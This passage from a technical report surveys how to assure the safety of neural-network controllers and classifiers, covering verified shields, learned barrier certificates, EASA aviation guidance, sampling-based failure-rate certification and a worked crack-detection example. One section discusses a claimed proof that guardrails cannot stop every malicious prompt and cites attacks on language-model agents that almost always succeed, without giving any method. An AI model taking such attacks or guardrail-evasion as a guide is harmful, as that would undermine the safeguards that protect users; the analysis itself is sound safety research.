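### Shields only where a verifier failed

A shield checks every action that a network proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. These checks take time at every step, and the replacement may be safe but useless for the task. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore uses a shield only where a verifier could not show that the network is safe by itself.

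The robot's controller has two networks. A large one summarises camera images and instructions as a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small one, with two layers of 32 units, takes this list and readings from simple safety sensors, such as 11 laser distance measurements, and outputs the action. The safety rules refer only to these sensor readings. For instance, a rule might forbid driving forward when there is an obstacle directly ahead.

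The verifier looks for regions of sensor readings and summaries in which the small network obeys the rules. It covers every summary the large network could produce, so the result doesn't depend on whether the large network summarizes the scene correctly. The shield checks each action only outside the certified regions. In three simulated tasks, the shielded robots broke no safety rules, and the shield rarely intervened. Corsi and colleagues also transferred one controller to a physical robot without retraining it.

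The theoretical guarantee is weaker than those results. Because the verifier works by sampling, it guarantees only with a stated probability that at most a small share ρ of the certified region is unsafe. Suppose ρ is 0.1% and the certified region makes up 90% of all possible inputs. A robot that met all inputs equally often would then break a rule in at most 0.09% of steps. But robots spend most of their time in a few kinds of situation. If this one met the unsafe inputs 50 times as often as that, the bound would rise to 4.5%.

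### Certificates that a network learns

The vehicle's safe envelope is an example of a barrier function, a formula that proves a system can't leave a safe set. Let h = v²/10 − d, which is zero or negative inside the envelope. The system stays inside if h always obeys

dh/dt ≤ −γh

for some positive constant γ. This is Min and Azizan's obstacle rule with the sign reversed: the closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may rise. Full braking keeps h constant, so there is always an action that satisfies the condition. A related certificate, the Lyapunov function, proves that a system settles at a target. It works like a store of energy that is empty only at the target and keeps draining everywhere else.

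Finding such a formula by hand for a complicated machine takes a lot of luck. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys methods that train a neural network as the certificate, usually together with the controller. The training algorithm samples states, uses the equations of motion to calculate how h would change, and penalises violations of the condition. Researchers have applied these methods to drones flying through propeller turbulence and to groups of more than 1,000 vehicles or robots.

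A certificate that satisfies the condition at every sampled state can still fail between samples. Suppose a limit on how fast the functions change lets engineers rule out such failures by checking a grid with 100 values per variable. The grid has 10,000 states for two variables and a trillion for six. A verifier can often check large regions at once, so these figures don't predict how many samples a particular certificate needs. A developer may have to try it to find out.

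A computer can easily generate these samples if engineers know the equations of motion. Data is scarce again if they have to learn the equations from a few recordings of a new machine. Most of the theory in the survey also assumes that the controller knows the system's full state, which a perception network has to estimate.

### What aviation certifiers ask for

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which sets out what the agency expects from developers. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Its guidance is preliminary and not binding.

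EASA's objective LM-04 asks the applicant to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". The accompanying text says that for large models such as neural networks, these bounds are often too loose to be useful "without an unreasonable amount of training data". One of its formulas depends on the VC dimension, the measure of a model class's flexibility that Hanneke and Shaeiri also use. Even with a VC dimension of only 10, 300 examples and 95% confidence, this formula allows a gap of 38 percentage points between the error rates in training and in operation. EASA suggests using a test set instead, which it says must be large and separate from the training data.

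The data must also be complete and representative of the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background in an image. One of its suggestions is a program that estimates whether data belong to the domain. It should give high probabilities to data from inside the domain and low ones to data from outside.

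EASA wants developers to test on real data where possible and to use synthetic data as a supplement, for example to cover conditions at the edge of what an aircraft can do. The exception is a network that imitates an accurate simulation, since all of its data may come from that simulation. Developers can add altered or generated images more freely to the training data, including inputs that mislead the network and were found by a solver.

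Two further rules matter for a team with little data. If a network fails its final test and the team revises it, the old test set may no longer be valid, and the team may have to collect a new one. EASA also doesn't accept components that keep learning while in use.

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes a two-year project that tested methods for meeting these objectives on speech recognition for air traffic control, aircraft damage detection, and collision avoidance. Generalisation bounds were precise for moderate-sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. More than 15 factors affect whether a data set is complete and representative, and no method the project tested could isolate any of them. All the methods gave "fuzzy" information that an expert had to interpret. For the most part, formal methods could prove only local properties, such as robustness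 around a particular input.

The guidance is slowly turning into regulation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, which responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reported a three-month consultation period. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* described EASA and its American counterpart as still developing their guidance.

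Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that existing procedures can assure learned components in selected applications, such as recognising runway signs, up to design assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels. They consider the standard methods insufficient for more critical functions. Their Safety Nets are meant for those functions but require a complete table of correct answers.

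### Certifying a failure rate by sampling

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate with an explicit number. An authority first decides what failure rate is acceptable and which variations in the input the system must withstand. The developer then estimates the failure rate by sampling:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies.
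2. Record the highest score that the network gives to any wrong class on each copy.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong score would exceed a chosen threshold.
5. Repeat this for n images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The method needs no access to the weights. On small collision-avoidance networks, its estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours.

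That accuracy is far too low for the emergency brake in Levy and Perl's example, which has a target of one failure in a billion operating hours. With 300 images and 99% confidence, the margin in step 5 is 8.8 percentage points. Reducing it to one in a billion would take about 2.3 billion billion images. Step 4 has a similar weakness, because a test on a thousand altered copies can't show whether the curve is accurate for events that happen once in a billion times.

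The procedure also starts from images that the network already gets right and measures how often small changes make its answer wrong, so it doesn't count pedestrians whom the network misses in the original images. Its main advantage for a new application is that it divides the work between the authority and the developer. The authority must state the acceptable risk before anyone sees the result, and the developer must repeat the procedure whenever the system or its conditions change.

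### Does NIST's proof apply?

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every malicious prompt. If the proof applied to all neural networks, there would be little hope for guarantees of any kind.

The proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) concerns statements of the form "no program shorter than n bits prints the prompt x". For large n, the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, but no checker can prove it for any of them. If one could, a program shorter than n bits could search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement and then print the prompt, which would make the statement false.

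Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will always get past the guardrails. But blocking a prompt doesn't require proving anything about the length of programs. A filter that refuses every prompt stops all the harmful ones, so the conclusion can hold only for filters that also let useful prompts through. The proof never uses that condition. Vassilev's practical advice, to keep searching for new attacks and limit the damage they can do, has better support. The paper cites experiments in which attacks on language-model agents succeeded almost every time.

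The result is about systems that hold information somebody might extract through prompts. A network that takes a fixed-size photograph and outputs "clear" or "inspect" holds no such information. The heater layer from earlier also shows that a simple rule can hold for every input.

According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is safe, or whether a system that rewrites itself will remain safe. The question is decidable for a single fixed, finite system, though the computation may be too long to carry out. A network with frozen weights is such a system, but retraining produces a different network, which needs a new check.

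### Three hundred photographs of a new part

Suppose a factory starts making a new metal bracket for aircraft and wants a network to help find cracks. The team has 300 labelled photographs, 60 of cracked brackets and 240 of sound ones. The network gives each photograph a crack score between 0 and 1. The system then either clears the bracket or sends it to a human inspector, who serves as the fallback.

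The team trains on half of each group and keeps the rest, 30 cracked and 120 sound, to set the threshold. If the lowest score among the 30 cracked brackets is 0.12, the system clears only brackets that score below 0.12. With 95% confidence, it will clear at most 9.5% of cracked brackets. A fixed detector that passes 30 tests has the same bound, but here the bound holds however bad the network is, though a bad network clears fewer brackets. If 45 of the 120 sound brackets score 0.12 or more, inspectors will have to look at about 38% of the sound ones.

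Whether 9.5% is acceptable depends on the bracket. If one in 100 is cracked, a batch of 10,000 contains about 100 cracked brackets, and the system could clear nine or ten of them without exceeding the bound. That might be tolerable for a bracket that holds a reading lamp, but not for one that holds an engine. The MLEAP Consortium's target for detecting aircraft damage was 95%. The team would need to test the system on 59 cracked brackets to establish that it misses at most 5% of cracks, which would leave one for training.

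Even the 9.5% bound holds only if the 30 examples are independent. If the 30 photographs show six cracked brackets from five angles each, the team has only six independent examples, and the bound rises to 39%. The team could draw realistic cracks on photographs of sound brackets and train on those. But a test on 10,000 drawn cracks would measure how often the network misses drawn cracks, which may differ from how often it misses real ones.

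Other methods can give firmer guarantees about other parts of the system:

| Method | What it can certify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safe envelope for the arm that holds the camera | The arm never hits the bracket, if its model and sensors are right | Whether the bracket is cracked |
| Ordinary code in front of the network | No bracket from an unapproved supplier is cleared, if the records are right | Whether approved brackets are sound |
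| Verifier | A small change in brightness doesn't alter the answer for a given photograph | Whether that answer is right |
| Sampling as in Levy and Perl | Roughly how often noise spoils a right answer | Cracks missed in the original photograph |
| Threshold from 30 cracked brackets | At most 9.5% of similar cracks are missed, with 95% confidence | Cracks of a new kind |

The warehouse vehicle's monitor can use a formula to determine when the vehicle must brake, but there is no such formula for when a bracket must go to the inspector. The best available signal is the network's own crack score, so the fallback is only as reliable as the network's ability to give cracked brackets a high score.

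### What a framework would have to deliver

The bracket team needs rules for six things, and existing frameworks provide some of them:

| What the team needs | EASA's concept paper | Levy and Perl | Corsi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated prior assumptions | Partly, through the choice of model | Partly, the shape of the score distribution | Partly, the sensor ranges |
| Requirements written before training | Yes | Acceptable risk, before certification | Safety rules only |
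| Error bounds honest about sample size | Yes, but no required figure | Only if the scores are normally distributed | Not for the task itself |
| Refusal outside the known domain | Tests with unfamiliar inputs | Needed, but no method given | Only for stated sensor readings |
| Safe fallback | Separate chapter on reducing risk | Yes, in outline | Yes |
| Re-approval as data arrive | Only for models that don't learn in use | Yes | New verification after retraining |

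Prior assumptions are the least developed item. EASA asks developers to record the model family, the loss and the training algorithm, all of which affect how a network treats unfamiliar brackets. With 30 cracked examples for training, the team would also have to write down what it expects of cracks, for example that a crack is still a crack when the bracket is rotated. That assumption justifies adding rotated photographs to the training data. If the team also wrote down that cracks are darker than the metal around them, an expert on castings might object that some reflect the light, which a list of training settings would not prompt the expert to do.

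Writing the requirements first also keeps the statistical bound valid. The bound no longer holds if the team decides after seeing the results that 9.5% is good enough, or that two of the missed cracks were too small to matter. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing aviation standards to the shift from requirements-based to data-based development. For the bracket, the team can combine the two approaches, because the rules about suppliers, camera settings and acceptable risk don't depend on the photographs.

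A program can reliably refuse unfamiliar brackets only when they differ in ways that the team can name. It can read the supplier and the alloy from the production records and stop any bracket for which either is new. Recognising an unfamiliar photograph is harder. The team can use its own photographs to test whether the program EASA suggests accepts familiar brackets. To test whether it rejects unfamiliar ones, the team needs examples of them, which it can collect only for changes it has thought of.

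More data alone is not enough for re-approval. Inspectors see only the brackets that the system didn't clear, so a missed crack never gets a label and the records make the network look better than it is. The factory would also have to send inspectors a random sample of cleared brackets. If they examine 2,995 of these and find no cracks, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared brackets is cracked.

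Repeating a test also gives a network more chances to pass by luck. Suppose the team wants to show that the network misses at most 1% of cracks, and tests it every month on 299 new cracked brackets, passing it only if it misses none. A network that misses slightly more than 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each time, and a 46% chance of passing at least once in a year. The team can keep the yearly risk at 5% by dividing it among the 12 tests, but each test then requires 546 cracked brackets.
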